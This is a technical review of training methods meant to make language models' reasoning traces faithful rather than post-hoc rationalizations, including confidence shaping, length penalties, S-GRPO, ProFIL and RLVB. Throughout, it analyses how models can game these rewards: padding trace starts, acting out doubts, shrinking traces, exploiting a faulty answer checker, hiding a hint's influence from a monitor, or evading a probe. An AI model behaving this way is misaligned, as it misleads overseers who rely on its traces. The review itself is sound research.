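Progressive confidence shaping works as follows. During training, a program cuts each trace at 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of its length and measures the model's belief in the correct answer at each cut, *c*₁ to *c*₆. For Countdown, it samples ten forced answers per cut. For the other tasks, it reads the probability directly. It then computes a premature confidence score:

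score = 0.5*c*₁ + 0.3*c*₂ + 0.1*c*₃ − 0.1*c*₄ − 0.3*c*₅ − 0.5*c*₆

Early belief raises the score and late belief lowers it. The program subtracts the score, multiplied by a coefficient η, from the trace's GRPO advantage. MRT also uses forced answers during training, but it rewards the gain from each stretch of reasoning separately.

Since the weights add up to zero, the adjustment is easier to read as a bonus for growth:

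bonus = η × [0.5(*c*₆ − *c*₁) + 0.3(*c*₅ − *c*₂) + 0.1(*c*₄ − *c*₃)]

The table gives the bonus with η = 1 for the three example traces and for five more invented ones, which all start from a belief of 0.10.

| Trace | Belief in the correct answer | Bonus |
|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 0.90, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.06 |
| GRADUAL | 0.10, 0.25, 0.45, 0.65, 0.85, 0.99 | 0.65 |
| WAVERING | 0.10, 0.60, 0.20, 0.70, 0.30, 0.99 | 0.41 |
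| Jump at the start | 0.10, 0.92, 0.94, 0.95, 0.97, 0.99 | 0.46 |
| Jump halfway | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.99, 0.99, 0.99 | 0.80 |
| Jump at the end | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.99 | 0.45 |
| Wrong throughout | 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.10, 0.00 | −0.05 |
| Right, then wrong | 0.10, 0.90, 0.90, 0.10, 0.10, 0.00 | −0.37 |

Despite its name, the method gives the highest reward to a trace in which belief jumps halfway through, rather than one in which it rises steadily. A jump at the start earns about as much as a jump at the end. Any correct trace in which belief rises gets a bonus, so the method isn't really a penalty. Half of the largest term is belief at the end of the trace, which is nearly the same as being right, so the bonus also acts as a second outcome reward.

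As a measure, the score penalizes a model for already knowing the answer, which is why EARLY's bonus is tiny. This effect is weaker in training because, as with PACR, all traces on a question share the same starting belief. The useful comparison is between GRADUAL and the trace with the jump at the start, which differ by 0.18.

### Accuracy improved most on hard puzzles

All comparisons are with GRPO using only outcome rewards. SciQA here is a set of multiple-choice science questions, and DAPO is a collection of math problems from which Gai and colleagues kept the hard ones.

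| Task | Model | Outcome reward only | With shaping |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | Qwen2.5-3B | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Countdown, harder | Qwen2.5-3B | 19.1% | 61.1% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-1.7B | 68.5% | 72.6% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-4B | 73.9% | 76.8% |
| SciQA | Qwen3-8B | 71.7% | 77.5% |
| DAPO, hard problems | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 32.2% | 35.1% |

They also tested a 1.5-billion-parameter mathematics model on two competitions with 30 problems each. With 64 attempts per problem, the share of problems it solved at least once rose from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2025 and from 10.0% to 16.7% on HMMT, a gain of two problems on each. They chose which version of the model to test by its HMMT results, which makes the HMMT comparison less reliable.

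The 42-point gain on harder Countdown is by far the largest, and part of it comes from credit for partial progress. A wrong trace can earn a bonus if the model would have answered correctly when stopped 60% or 80% of the way through. To remove this credit, Gai and colleagues applied the adjustment only to correct traces. Accuracy still rose by 24.0 points, which they take as proof that punishing premature confidence helps on its own.

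The numbers don't quite support that reading. On harder Countdown, η was only 0.01, so no trace could get a bonus above 0.009. In a GRPO group with both right and wrong answers, the advantage of a right answer differs from that of a wrong one by at least 2. So the bonus can have much effect only when all eight traces in a group are right or all are wrong. If the correct-only version used the same η, its bonus mattered mostly in groups where every trace was right, and at 19.1% accuracy those can't have been common at first.

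A failed baseline would better explain the size of the gain. With 128 attempts at each of the harder puzzles, the outcome-only model solved only 24.0% of them, so it was repeating itself. The model trained with shaping solved 81.2%. The baseline's accuracy is given as about 30% in an appendix, not 19.1%, which suggests that results varied between runs or checkpoints. Perhaps outcome-only training sometimes makes the reasoning disappear, and a small push towards later answers prevents this. That would be useful, but repeated runs of both methods would be needed to distinguish it from luck. Another helpful control would give every correct trace the same small bonus, whatever the shape of its trajectory.

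The gains on SciQA are smaller but don't depend on rescuing a failed run. They may also be weak evidence about deliberation. After outcome training on SciQA, the average premature confidence score was −0.033, −0.012 and 0.031 for the three models in order of size, whereas GRADUAL would score −0.65. Average belief in the correct answer barely changed between the start and end of these traces, as one would expect if most questions called for recall.

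### Did the reasoning get better?

The premature confidence score fell in training, from −0.018 to −0.298 on harder Countdown and from −0.276 to −0.444 on the easier version. The training worked as intended, but the drop can't show that the reasoning improved, because the training optimized this score. The score also depends on accuracy. A trace that never finds the correct answer scores about zero, so solving more puzzles lowers the average even if the successful traces look the same as before. On the easier version, accuracy rose by only 2 points, too little to explain the drop, so confidence must have developed differently over the successful traces.

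The audit by o3-mini is independent of the reward. On harder Countdown, the share of traces with at least one flaw fell from 93.5% to 45.5%. Since every wrong answer counts as a flaw, roughly four fifths of that fall follows from the higher accuracy. The figures for correct traces are more informative:

| Correct traces with a flaw | Outcome reward only | With shaping |
|---|---|---|
| Countdown, easier | 11.2% | 3.1% |
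| Countdown, harder | 23.5% | 9.2% |
| SciQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 58.3% | 43.4% |

This is the best evidence that shaping improved the text, especially on easier Countdown, where both models solved about the same share of puzzles. Like GPT-5's ratings for PACR, it measures only logical faithfulness, so a model that had become better at defending an answer it had already chosen would also score well. This is less of a problem on Countdown than on most tasks, because a trace that reaches a working equation through valid arithmetic contains most of what a solution requires.

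Gai and colleagues then tested faithfulness by adding misleading hints to mathematics problems and counting how often the trace mentioned them. Shaping raised the rate from 15.2% to 22.2% on AIME and from 5.4% to 8.2% on GSM-Hard, a set of grade-school problems with awkward numbers. They argue that a model that hasn't committed to an answer in advance is more likely to mention what influenced it.

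The measure is too loose to establish this. A trace counts as transparent if it mentions the hint, whether or not the hint affected the answer. A model that ignores a hint has nothing to disclose, and one that mentions a professor's answer and rejects it shows good judgement, which isn't the same as faithfulness. The study doesn't report the relevant figure, which is how often the trace mentions the hint when the hint changed the answer.

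Whether a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the hint's form. *Unspoken Hints* (Marioriyad, Adim and colleagues, 2025) used the same kinds of hints, with the answer either attributed to a professor or labelled as restricted data. Some hints stated the answer and others gave an expression to work out. On AIME, Gemini 2 Flash never acknowledged the professor's hint when it stated the correct answer, but did so 78% of the time when the hint was an expression with two operations. The program Gai and colleagues used to find acknowledgements counts copying an expression as an acknowledgement. Both of their models saw the same hints, so the mix of hint forms can't explain the increase in acknowledgements, but a greater tendency to copy expressions from the prompt could explain some of it.

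### Learning to fail early answering

A model trained this way gets its bonus when its forced answers are wrong early on and right later. Working through the problem produces this pattern, but so do other changes to the trace.

Suppose a model finds the answer at token 150 of a 1,000-token trace and spends the rest checking it. Its belief in the answer jumps from 0.10 to 0.99 before the second checkpoint, so with η = 1 it earns a bonus of about 0.45. If it stops at token 300 instead, the answer arrives halfway through the trace and the bonus rises to 0.80, even though the model reached the answer by the same derivation and at the same token. Padding the start of the trace with a restatement of the question would work equally well. Gai and colleagues don't report trace lengths, so it isn't clear whether either happened.

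On questions the model can answer at once, the incentive is worse. A trace that stays confident, like EARLY, earns 0.06, while one that starts at 0.90, drops to 0.30 for two checkpoints and then recovers earns 0.29. The model would get the larger bonus by writing a convincing case for a wrong option and then dismissing it, in effect acting out doubts about an answer it already had. The trace would then look less like rationalization but be a less accurate record of how the model got its answer.

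*CRoS* (2026) provides direct evidence that models exploit rewards of this type. A model was rewarded when cutting its trace short changed the answer, with the aim of making the answer depend on the reasoning. Traces shrank to an average of 350 tokens, compared with 1,890 under an outcome reward, and the share of informative steps fell from 52% to 41%. Many traces no longer derived the answer explicitly. *CRoS* explains that cutting a trace removes information as well as reasoning, so a model can make the cut change the answer by changing where it puts the information. The bonus from Gai's group has a different formula and uses the correct answer, which may make it harder to exploit, but it relies on the same kind of cut.

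A model's final answer can also be predictable even when it fails a forced answer. Wang and Zhu tested a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on MATH-500 after 10% of each trace. On 70% of the problems, at least six of eight free continuations reached the correct answer, but a forced answer was correct on only 34%. They interpret this as the model knowing the answer before it can say it. Their examples look more like long multiplication, where the result is predictable before the model has worked it out. When forced to give the square root of *f*(*f*(*f*(*f*(1)))), where *f*(*x*) = 2^*x*, the model answered 4, an intermediate value, while all eight continuations reached the correct answer, 256. Training a model to fail when forced to answer early could therefore leave its final answer just as predictable.

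The score also tracks belief in the correct answer only. A model that fixes on a wrong answer before it starts will have low belief in the correct one throughout, so its score will be close to zero. In *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, Zhang and colleagues showed this problem by training a model with a faulty answer checker that accepted any number divisible by five, then trying to identify the traces that exploited the fault. Confidence in the correct answer gave an AUC of 0.10, far worse than guessing, because the model was confident in a different answer in the exploiting traces. A measure of how concentrated the model's belief was on any answer, correct or not, gave 0.90. This supports the idea that early confidence marks shortcuts, but it also suggests that the training signal from Gai's group would miss many of them.

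### Models rewarded for early confidence

Gai and colleagues give little space to the experiment that bears most directly on whether process rewards teach models to decide first. For each of four versions of Countdown, they trained one model with η = 1 and another with η = −1. The negative sign reverses the bonus, so the second model received more reward when its belief in the correct answer was high early and low late.

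They trained these pairs to measure "reasoning utility", the accuracy a model gains by reasoning its way to an answer instead of committing early. They estimated it as the difference in accuracy between the two models. This difference grew as the puzzles became harder, then shrank on the hardest ones, which both models tended to fail. So the model rewarded for early confidence was clearly less accurate on at least some of these puzzles.

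However, the reversed reward also works against finishing with the correct answer, so it isn't a clean reward for deciding early. The normal reward gives extra credit for finishing correctly, and reversing it flips the sign of every bonus in the table of invented traces. GRADUAL then loses 0.65 and the jump at the start loses 0.46, so finding the answer early does score better than finding it gradually. But a trace that is wrong throughout gains 0.05, and one that has the right answer and abandons it gains 0.37.

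In groups with both right and wrong traces, the outcome reward still outweighs the bonus, because the advantages of right and wrong traces differ by at least 2 and the bonuses by at most 1.8. When all eight traces are right, the outcome reward has no effect, and the reversed bonus favours the traces that gained least from their reasoning. This effect, rather than premature commitment, could explain some of the accuracy gap. The coefficients were also 10 to 100 times larger than in the successful Countdown runs, where Gai and colleagues had kept η small on the harder puzzles to avoid penalizing the model too heavily early in training.

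The paper explains when premature confidence develops with two factors, reasoning utility and reasoning accessibility. Accessibility is how likely the model is to write progressively confident traces early in training, and the paper estimates it from the premature confidence score of an early checkpoint. If a model rarely produces a useful trace, an outcome reward has little to reinforce except good guesses.

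Two comparisons support the account. Of two Countdown versions with similar utility, the one with higher accessibility produced a less prematurely confident model after training. Of the other two, which had similar accessibility, the one with higher utility did. Four tasks are a small sample for separating two causes. The accessibility comparison also uses the same score before and after training, so it may show only that models which begin with progressive traces tend to keep them. Still, the account fits Yu and colleagues' finding that 64 example traces were enough to turn a fall in reliance on the trace into a rise.

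The account could also explain why shaping helped much more on the harder version of Countdown than on the easier one, even though reasoning utility was higher on the easier one. Useful traces are rarer on harder puzzles, so outcome training alone is more likely to go wrong, and shaping has more to correct.

Gai and colleagues report almost nothing about the reversed models beyond the accuracy gap. They give no belief trajectories, flaw counts, trace lengths or results with hints for these models. The appendices list settings for the other Countdown runs but don't mention the reversed models. It is therefore unknown whether these models committed earlier than models trained on outcomes alone, or what they wrote after committing.

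The reversed models may have written very little. A model can make the correct answer available earliest in Countdown by putting the equation in the first line, and outcome training alone had already produced models that did this and stopped. A reversed model that did the same would have decided first without rationalizing. It would also have been rationalizing if it had followed the equation with a long, invented search.

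Running the existing audit on the reversed models would begin to distinguish these cases. Inserting correct steps into a trace heading for a wrong answer would be a stronger test. Both tests should compare the reversed models with a model trained on outcomes alone, because training with η = 1 pushes a model in the opposite direction.

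## Length penalties, early-exit rewards and filtering out text after the decision

Progressive confidence shaping encourages a model to settle later. Other training methods try to make traces shorter, and some act directly on the text that follows the decision. A trace can get shorter because the model decides earlier, because it stops sooner after deciding, or because it leaves out reasoning it needed. Suppose a model used to write 1,000 tokens and settle on its answer at token 600. After training, it writes 700:

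| Trace | Settles at token | Settles at this share of the trace | Tokens after settling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 600 | 60% | 400 |
| Decides earlier | 300 | 43% | 400 |
| Stops sooner after deciding | 600 | 86% | 100 |
| Leaves out needed reasoning | 700, on a guess | 100% | 0 |

Percentages alone would mislead here, since stopping sooner makes an unchanged decision look later.

*Concise-9B* (2026) found signs of all three changes when it compared Qwen3.5-9B with a version trained to think more briefly. Average length fell from 12,643 tokens to 8,229. The trained version fixed its answer about 600 tokens sooner and wrote 3,814 fewer tokens afterward. But relative to the length of the trace, it fixed its answer later, at 55% on average instead of 41%.

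The concise model solved 930 of the hard problems, while the original, stopped at the same lengths, solved 866. This suggests that the concise model had learned more than to cut the original's reasoning short. But it also lost some useful reasoning. With a limit of 80,000 tokens, it solved 25 fewer hard problems and 15 fewer competition problems than the original. On the competition problems, the original often found the answer only after 32,000 tokens.

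### Length penalties don't depend on when the model decides

*Efficient Reasoning Training Does Not Always Harm CoT Faithfulness and Monitorability* (Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares three common ways of pressuring models to shorten their reasoning. In the table, *c* is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α and β set the strength of the pressure.

| Method | Reward |
|---|---|
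| ThinkPrune | *c*, after cutting the response off at a fixed limit |
| L1 | *c* − α × (distance from a target length given in the prompt) |
| Group length penalty | *c* + β × λ, where λ runs from +0.5 for the shortest response in the group to −0.5 for the longest |

Under the group length penalty, a wrong response can lose reward for being long but can't gain any for being short.

If EARLY, GRADUAL and WAVERING are equally long, each method gives them the same reward. The traces differ in how much the model could cut. It could stop EARLY before the first word and still answer correctly, but would have to continue GRADUAL to checkpoint 4. Length pressure therefore rewards a model most when it can answer without a trace, whether it knows the answer or guesses well. *RecGPT-Mobile-V2 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that predicts users' queries, also warns that a short trace may mean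 either that the user's intent was obvious or that the model guessed a popular query without using its input.

As training goes on, a length penalty probably removes redundant text first and then reasoning the model needs. In *Implicit Compression Regularization* (2026), shorter responses were more often correct early in training, but this correlation weakened as the penalty continued. A stronger penalty shortened responses faster but also lowered accuracy faster. *Stepwise Penalization for Length-Efficient Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) similarly found that a penalty on total length left accuracy lower than its own method, which penalizes individual steps but spares the informative ones.

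The effect of a length penalty also depends on how hard the training problems are. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Efficient Reasoning*, trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with a reward of 1 for correct traces of up to 4,000 tokens and 0 for everything else. When they trained it on problems it usually solved, its traces shortened smoothly, and its accuracy on AIME 2025 matched that of a model trained on the full set. When they used problems it solved half the time or less, its traces collapsed and its accuracy dropped on several benchmarks.

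Wu and colleagues blame a length penalty applied to wrong traces, but under this reward every wrong trace receives 0, whatever its length. The other cause they mention, a shortage of positive rewards, fits better. Few correct traces on hard problems are short enough to receive any reward, and some of those may be lucky guesses.

In another run, Wu and colleagues left wrong traces out of the update, so the model learned only from short correct traces, which earned 1, and long correct ones, which earned 0. After about 400 steps, its traces became very short and it stopped reasoning. Wrong guesses carried no penalty, so skipping the reasoning was the easiest way to earn the reward.

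### Shorter traces can hide what influenced the answer

Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained three models with these methods and tested the traces in two ways. They first measured how much a trace helped other models predict how the model that wrote it would answer similar questions. This benefit fell in 11 of 15 settings, but the fall is weak evidence about rationalization because it happened mainly because the trained models answered less consistently, which no explanation could make up for.

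In the other, more relevant test, the researchers added a sentence such as "Most frequently, doctors diagnose this as D" to medical questions to steer the model towards a wrong option. They then checked whether a monitor reading only the trace could detect that the sentence had influenced the answer. The monitor scored nearly as well on most trained models as on the originals. When the prompt limited the L1 models to 512 tokens, however, its score fell by more than 0.2 for all three, in one case from 0.87 to 0.62.

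With Qwen3-8B, the monitor judged that the trace ignored the added sentence in 40% of the responses that gave the suggested answer, compared with 6% for the original model. In a printed example, the original model's trace gives the sentence as its reason, while the shortened trace gives clinical reasons for the same wrong drug. This looks like rationalization, since an irrelevant sentence determined the answer and the stated reasons changed to fit that answer.

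The effect doesn't seem to be a fixed habit, though. Lewis-Lim and colleagues set L1's budget in the prompt, so the same trained model produced traces of different lengths. With a budget of 3,000 tokens, Qwen3-4B lost little, so much of the effect comes from a tight budget at the time of answering. Even the short traces usually revealed when a user's views had influenced an answer.

### S-GRPO pays most for the first correct exit

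Dai, Yang and Si (2025), in *S-GRPO*, reward correct answers according to how early in a trace the model can give them. Ordinary GRPO compares separate traces, while S-GRPO compares different stopping points in one trace:

1. The model writes a full trace and an answer.
2. A program cuts the trace at eight random points and inserts an instruction to stop thinking and answer.
3. The first correct answer along the trace earns 1, the next earns 1/2, the next 1/4, and so on. Wrong answers earn 0.
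4. Each answer's advantage is its reward minus the average for that trace.

Here are the rewards if the six checkpoints of the example traces serve as exits and the model always gives its favoured answer:

| Trace | Exit 1 | Exit 2 | Exit 3 | Exit 4 | Exit 5 | Full trace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EARLY | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.13 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| GRADUAL | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| WAVERING | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |

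GRADUAL's average is 0.29, so stopping at exit 4 has an advantage of +0.71 and completing the trace has an advantage of −0.04. Completing EARLY has an advantage of −0.30, even though its answer is correct.

Each stretch of reasoning text is part of every response that stops after it, so the net push on that stretch is the sum of those responses' advantages. (This leaves out a division by response length, which gives early exits more weight.) In GRADUAL, the text leading up to exit 4 gets +0.88, and the last stretch gets −0.04. In WAVERING, every stretch after exit 2 gets a negative push, including the last, where belief rises from 0.30 to 0.99. Here S-GRPO discourages the text that settled the question, because the model had already given the right answer once.

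The reward can also favour stopping before the model is sure. Because the model samples its answers, a belief of 0.10 in the correct answer means it answers correctly one time in ten. If GRADUAL's other exits stay as they are, stopping at exit 1 has a positive average advantage when the chance of being right there is above about 30%.

The table shows average accuracy and length on four mathematics benchmarks and GPQA-Diamond.

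| Model | Outcome reward only | With a length penalty | S-GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B | 76.0%, 9,248 tokens | 74.5%, 3,700 | 76.1%, 3,556 |
| DeepSeek distilled 14B | 79.2%, 6,809 tokens | 77.2%, 3,699 | 81.1%, 3,253 |
| Qwen3-8B | 82.3%, 8,150 tokens | 82.6%, 4,914 | 84.3%, 4,922 |
| Qwen3-14B | 85.5%, 7,521 tokens | 84.5%, 4,604 | 85.8%, 4,322 |

S-GRPO was at least as accurate as outcome-only training while using 38–60% as many tokens, and it was more accurate than the length penalty at similar lengths. For the distilled 14B model, its lead over outcome-only training comes entirely from MATH-500, where the outcome-only model scored 84.0%, down from 93.5% before training.

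In the ablations on Qwen3-8B, the size of the decay mattered. When every correct exit earned a reward of 1, traces stayed long, at 8,179 tokens. When only the first correct exit was rewarded, length fell to 4,390 tokens, but average accuracy fell to 81.7%, and accuracy on AIME 2024 dropped from 77.3% to 69.6%. The stricter reward apparently removed reasoning that the model needed for correct answers.

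Better-timed stopping probably explains little of any gain in accuracy. Zhou, Rong and Lin (2026) calculated in *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* that a perfect stopping rule, with access to the correct answers, would have raised accuracy on mathematics problems by 1.8 points for a 1.5-billion-parameter model and 2.5 points for a 7-billion-parameter one. None of the practical rules they tried both raised accuracy and saved tokens.

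S-GRPO may also have made models reach answers earlier. On one grade-school problem, the original model answered wrongly when stopped at the length of the S-GRPO model's trace. Under tight token limits, the S-GRPO models were also more accurate than the originals, though this may be partly because they finished within the limit more often. Dai and colleagues don't report how the position of the first correct exit changed over training, but could plot it from the forced answers they already collect.

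S-GRPO gives a model little reason to write a long justification after deciding, regardless of how it affects the timing of the decision. A model that learned to decide first under this reward would more likely give only the answer.

### Training a model to report its confidence

Traces can also get shorter without any reward for brevity. *Learning to Stop Without Learning to Stop* (Hosseini, Tigalappanavara and colleagues, September 2026) introduced a supervised method called ConfSFT. Wherever a trace contains the word "Wait", a program makes the model answer at that point and computes its confidence from the probabilities of the answer's tokens. The model then learns to complete the phrase "my confidence in the answer so far is" with that percentage. The training loss covers only the percentage, so the objective doesn't favour short traces, early decisions or correct answers.

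Across five benchmarks, average length fell by 10–19% in four models, and average accuracy stayed within about a point of the original. On LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems, however, Qwen3-4B lost 1.9 points and gpt-oss-20b lost 2.9, with confidence intervals that exclude zero. When the researchers shuffled the confidence labels among the examples, length barely changed in one model and rose by 4% in another, so the reductions depended on labels that matched the model's actual confidence.

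Hosseini and colleagues found that, before training, one model wrote a median of 1,766 tokens after first reaching 95% confidence, so there was plenty of text to cut. They don't report this figure after training, so the cuts could have come before or after the decision. The shares of text devoted to planning, calculating and checking changed little, which is some evidence that the model didn't only drop checks at the end. Either way, a model can learn to write shorter traces without any reward for deciding early.

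### ProFIL withholds reward from padded traces

Parekh and Goyal target text after the decision directly. Their method, ProFIL (probe-filtered reinforcement learning), adds a filter to GRPO:

1. Before training, a program forces an answer after each step of the original model's traces. It labels every step after the first correct answer as post-commitment text.
2. An activation probe learns to predict these labels from the original model's internal activity. The researchers then freeze both the probe and a copy of that model.
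3. During training, the frozen copy reads each new trace, and the probe estimates the probability that each step is post-commitment text.
4. If the average probability reaches a threshold, the trace's reward and advantage both become zero, even if its answer is correct. The threshold is 0.2 for LiveCodeBench and 0.5 elsewhere.

The filter stops reinforcing padded traces but doesn't penalize them, so the model learns from correct traces with less padding. A wrong trace that the probe flags also gets an advantage of zero instead of the negative advantage it would normally receive.

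The baseline is GRPO with outcome rewards alone. The "flagged" columns show the share of traces that the probe scored at 0.9 or higher. For ToolUse, where the model calls software tools, they show the average share of planning blocks flagged in each trace. Accuracy is measured on the final models, with the most likely next token selected at every step.

| Task | Flagged, outcome only | Flagged, ProFIL | Accuracy, outcome only | Accuracy, ProFIL | Change in length |
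|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.006 | 0.000 | 77.8% | 83.0% | −19% |
| LiveCodeBench | 0.267 | 0.076 | 21.4% | 18.3% | −4% |
| ToolUse | 0.527 | 0.468 | 52.9% | 55.9% | −18% |
| MMLU-Redux | 0.016 | 0.008 | 62.4% | 62.4% | +5% |

Parekh and Goyal describe these results as reductions of 11–100%. The 100% reduction was from three flagged traces in 500 to none. On MMLU-Redux, the number fell from eight to four. The 95% confidence intervals overlap on every task except LiveCodeBench, where flagged traces fell from 35 to 10 out of 131.

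LiveCodeBench is also the task where final accuracy fell, from 28 problems solved to 24. The paper's main table instead reports the highest accuracy each model reached during training, measured on sampled answers, which was 30% for outcome-only training and 37% for ProFIL. Picking the peak of a noisy curve can make either method look better than it is.

Each condition had a single training run, so none of the intervals account for differences between runs. This matters most for the 5-point gain on GSM8K, because the probe flagged only 1.4% of the outcome-only model's traces, even with a cutoff of 0.5. The filter may have had more to remove earlier in training, but luck could also explain much of the gain.

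Two checks by language-model judges that didn't see the probe's scores suggest the change is real but smaller. GPT-4.1 rated 49% of the outcome-only traces on LiveCodeBench as faithful, compared with 73% of the ProFIL traces. A judge also found the outcome-only trace more padded in 57% of LiveCodeBench pairs and 71% of GSM8K pairs, where 50% would mean no difference.

### The length-penalty control

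To check whether any pressure to be brief would have the same effect, the researchers trained another LiveCodeBench model with a reward that fell by 0.000025 per character, so a 12,000-character trace lost 0.30.

| LiveCodeBench | Outcome only | Length penalty | ProFIL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of traces flagged | 0.267 | 0.374 | 0.076 |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.199–0.349 | 0.296–0.459 | 0.042–0.135 |
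| Final accuracy | 21.4% | 22.9% | 18.3% |
| Average characters of reasoning | 12,382 | 11,349 | 11,875 |

Parekh and Goyal conclude that the length penalty made padding worse. It may have, because cutting needed and unneeded text alike could leave a larger share of padding. But the intervals for the two counts (35 flagged traces without the penalty and 49 with it) overlap, and each count comes from one run. The pairwise judge also found almost no difference between the two models, rating the outcome-only trace more padded in 51% of pairs. The difference between ProFIL and the length penalty is clearer. ProFIL produced far fewer flagged traces, even though its traces were slightly longer.

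Accuracy also complicates this comparison. A trace that never yields a correct forced answer has no commitment point by this definition, so its target score is zero, and a model that solves fewer problems will tend to look less padded. The loss of four problems is too small to explain a drop of 25 flagged traces, but a comparison restricted to correct traces would be conclusive. The researchers made that comparison for GSM8K and MMLU-Redux, but not for LiveCodeBench.

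### Changes of mind can count as padding

If *c* is the first step with a correct forced answer in a trace of *T* steps, the target score is:

padding = (*T* − *c*) / (*T* − 1)

Treating each checkpoint as a step gives 1.0 for EARLY, 0.4 for GRADUAL and 0.8 for WAVERING. WAVERING includes real changes of mind after checkpoint 2, but the text that resolves them counts as padding.

The filter averages over all six steps, which gives slightly lower scores of 0.83, 0.33 and 0.67. With a threshold of 0.5 and a perfect probe, only GRADUAL would keep its reward. In a group of just these three traces, it would get an advantage of +1.41 and the others would get zero.

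Parekh and Goyal argue that their definition preserves self-correction, because mistakes made before the first correct answer don't count as padding. That is true of the dragon problem, where the model gave 1,200 before it gave 200. But the definition doesn't protect self-correction when a model finds the right answer, doubts it and then returns to it.

How often this happens depends on the task. Zhou's group took 379 points in a 1.5-billion-parameter model's reasoning on MATH-500 where the model, if forced to answer, first gave the correct answer. They continued the reasoning from each point four times. At 348 of the points, all four continuations ended with the correct answer, so the later text rarely changed the outcome on these problems.

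But Zhou's group also found that such text can still be useful. At 90 of these points, they inserted a sentence claiming an error and giving a wrong answer. The model was right only 32.2% of the time when forced to answer immediately, but 93.6% of the time when it kept reasoning. Under ProFIL's definition, all the reasoning that led it back to the right answer would be padding. The researchers introduced these errors deliberately, but models also make errors on their own.

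The result is more extreme for addition. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) forced models to answer at points throughout their reasoning on four- and six-digit sums. The models could often give the correct sum before any reasoning, but they stopped giving it once they started working column by column, and gave it again near the end. Halfway through, at most 18.8% of traces had reached a point after which every forced answer was correct. Dalton suggests that partial results in the text may make the forced answer differ from the final one, so a changed answer doesn't always mean the model changed its mind. Either way, the first correct answer on this task is a poor sign that the model has committed to it.

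ProFIL could avoid the problem by using the last change of answer as its commitment point. WAVERING would then score 0, GRADUAL would stay at 0.4 and EARLY at 1.0.

### Stopping early doesn't make the reasoning matter more

Even with a better commitment point, the filter could reward a model for stopping without making its answer depend more on the trace. Suppose a model decides on 56 before it writes anything, then adds four lines explaining 7 × 8. Removing the explanation lowers the padding score to zero but doesn't change how the model decides. If the four lines were a rationalization, removing them also removes the evidence that the model decided first.

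A model could also improve its score by padding the start of its trace, as with progressive confidence shaping. The filter might have led to this on MMLU-Redux, where the flagged share halved while traces grew by 5%, though both changes are small.

Both changes improve temporal faithfulness but may not improve causal faithfulness. Parekh and Goyal don't report a test of causal faithfulness, such as how often altering steps changes each model's answer. Like the score from Gai's group, the filter can also miss text that defends a wrong answer, because no steps are labelled as padding in a trace that never reaches the correct answer.

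Training a model against a measure of its reasoning trace can change the text without changing the behaviour the measure was meant to detect. ProFIL prevents one way this can happen by applying its probe to a frozen copy of the original model as it reads the text. The trained model therefore can't lower its score by rearranging its own internal activity, but it can still do so by changing only its wording.

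Parekh and Goyal labelled new LiveCodeBench traces with fresh forced answers and checked whether the frozen probe could still separate padded traces from the rest. Its AUC was 1.000 for all three trained models and throughout training. Using a new probe trained on the ProFIL model's own activity, they also found much less padding in that model than in the outcome-only model (0.069 against 0.290).

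These results make it less likely that the model simply learned to evade the probe. But the perfect AUC is surprising, since the same probe scored 0.928 on held-out traces from the original model. Separating whole traces may be easier than labelling single steps. Measuring the share of padding with forced answers alone, before and after training, would give more direct evidence because it doesn't involve a probe.

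Another figure in the audit is hard to reconcile with the main result. The researchers tried to reduce padding by steering the model's activity while it wrote. Without any steering, the flagged share was 0.080, far below the outcome-only model's 0.267 and almost the same as ProFIL's 0.076. The 0.080 figure may come from a different set of problems or from the model before reinforcement learning. In the second case, outcome training created most of the padding, and ProFIL mainly kept it from appearing.

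## Training that ties the answer to the evidence

The timing of a decision can't show whether it was justified, so two approaches from 2026 don't rely on timing. One rewards a model for answering only when the evidence it has gathered points to a single answer. The other trains a model so that whatever determines its answer passes through its reasoning trace.

### Rewarding an answer only when the evidence settles it

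*Lazy Agents Answer Against Their Own Beliefs* (Sin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) introduced reinforcement learning with verifiable beliefs (RLVB). This method trains agents, models that act over several turns and see the result of each action. In one training task, an object is under one of several cups. On each turn, the agent reasons, writes a line listing the answers it still considers possible, and either lifts a cup or names one as its answer.

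The simulator contains the rules of the game, so it can compute the exact probability of each answer given the evidence so far. Suppose there are four cups with a red cylinder under cup 4, and the agent has lifted cups 1 and 3 without finding it. Given this evidence, cups 2 and 4 each have a probability of 0.5. An outcome reward would give the agent full credit for naming cup 4 now, even though it would be guessing.

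RLVB instead compares the agent's action with the choices of a "teacher", a program that acts on the exact probabilities:

reward = log(probability that the teacher takes this action)

For naming cup 4 at this point, the calculation is:

1. An answer now is right half the time, so its value is log 0.5 = −0.693.
2. Another lift would settle the question, but each extra turn multiplies the final payoff by 0.98. The value of lifting is log 0.98 = −0.020.
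3. The difference is −0.673. Dividing by a temperature of 0.1 gives −6.73, which the logistic function turns into a 0.12% chance that the teacher answers.
4. The teacher has no preference between the two cups, so cup 4 gets 0.06%, and the reward is log 0.0006 = −7.42.

The first two lifts score almost zero. The same formula gives these rewards for the rest of the episode:

| Cups still possible | Action | Reward |
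|---|---|---|
| 2 and 4 | Lift cup 2 | 0.00 |
| 2 and 4 | Answer cup 4 | −7.42 |
| 4 only | Answer cup 4 | −0.60 |
| 4 only | Lift another cup | −0.80 |
| 4 only | Answer cup 2 | −200 |

Training samples several alternative turns from the same point and reinforces the better ones, so only the differences matter. A guess costs more than 7, while a needless lift costs 0.2. (An appendix says that the teacher always answers once one option remains, which would make a needless lift far more expensive. The paper's other descriptions of the penalty match the smaller figure.)

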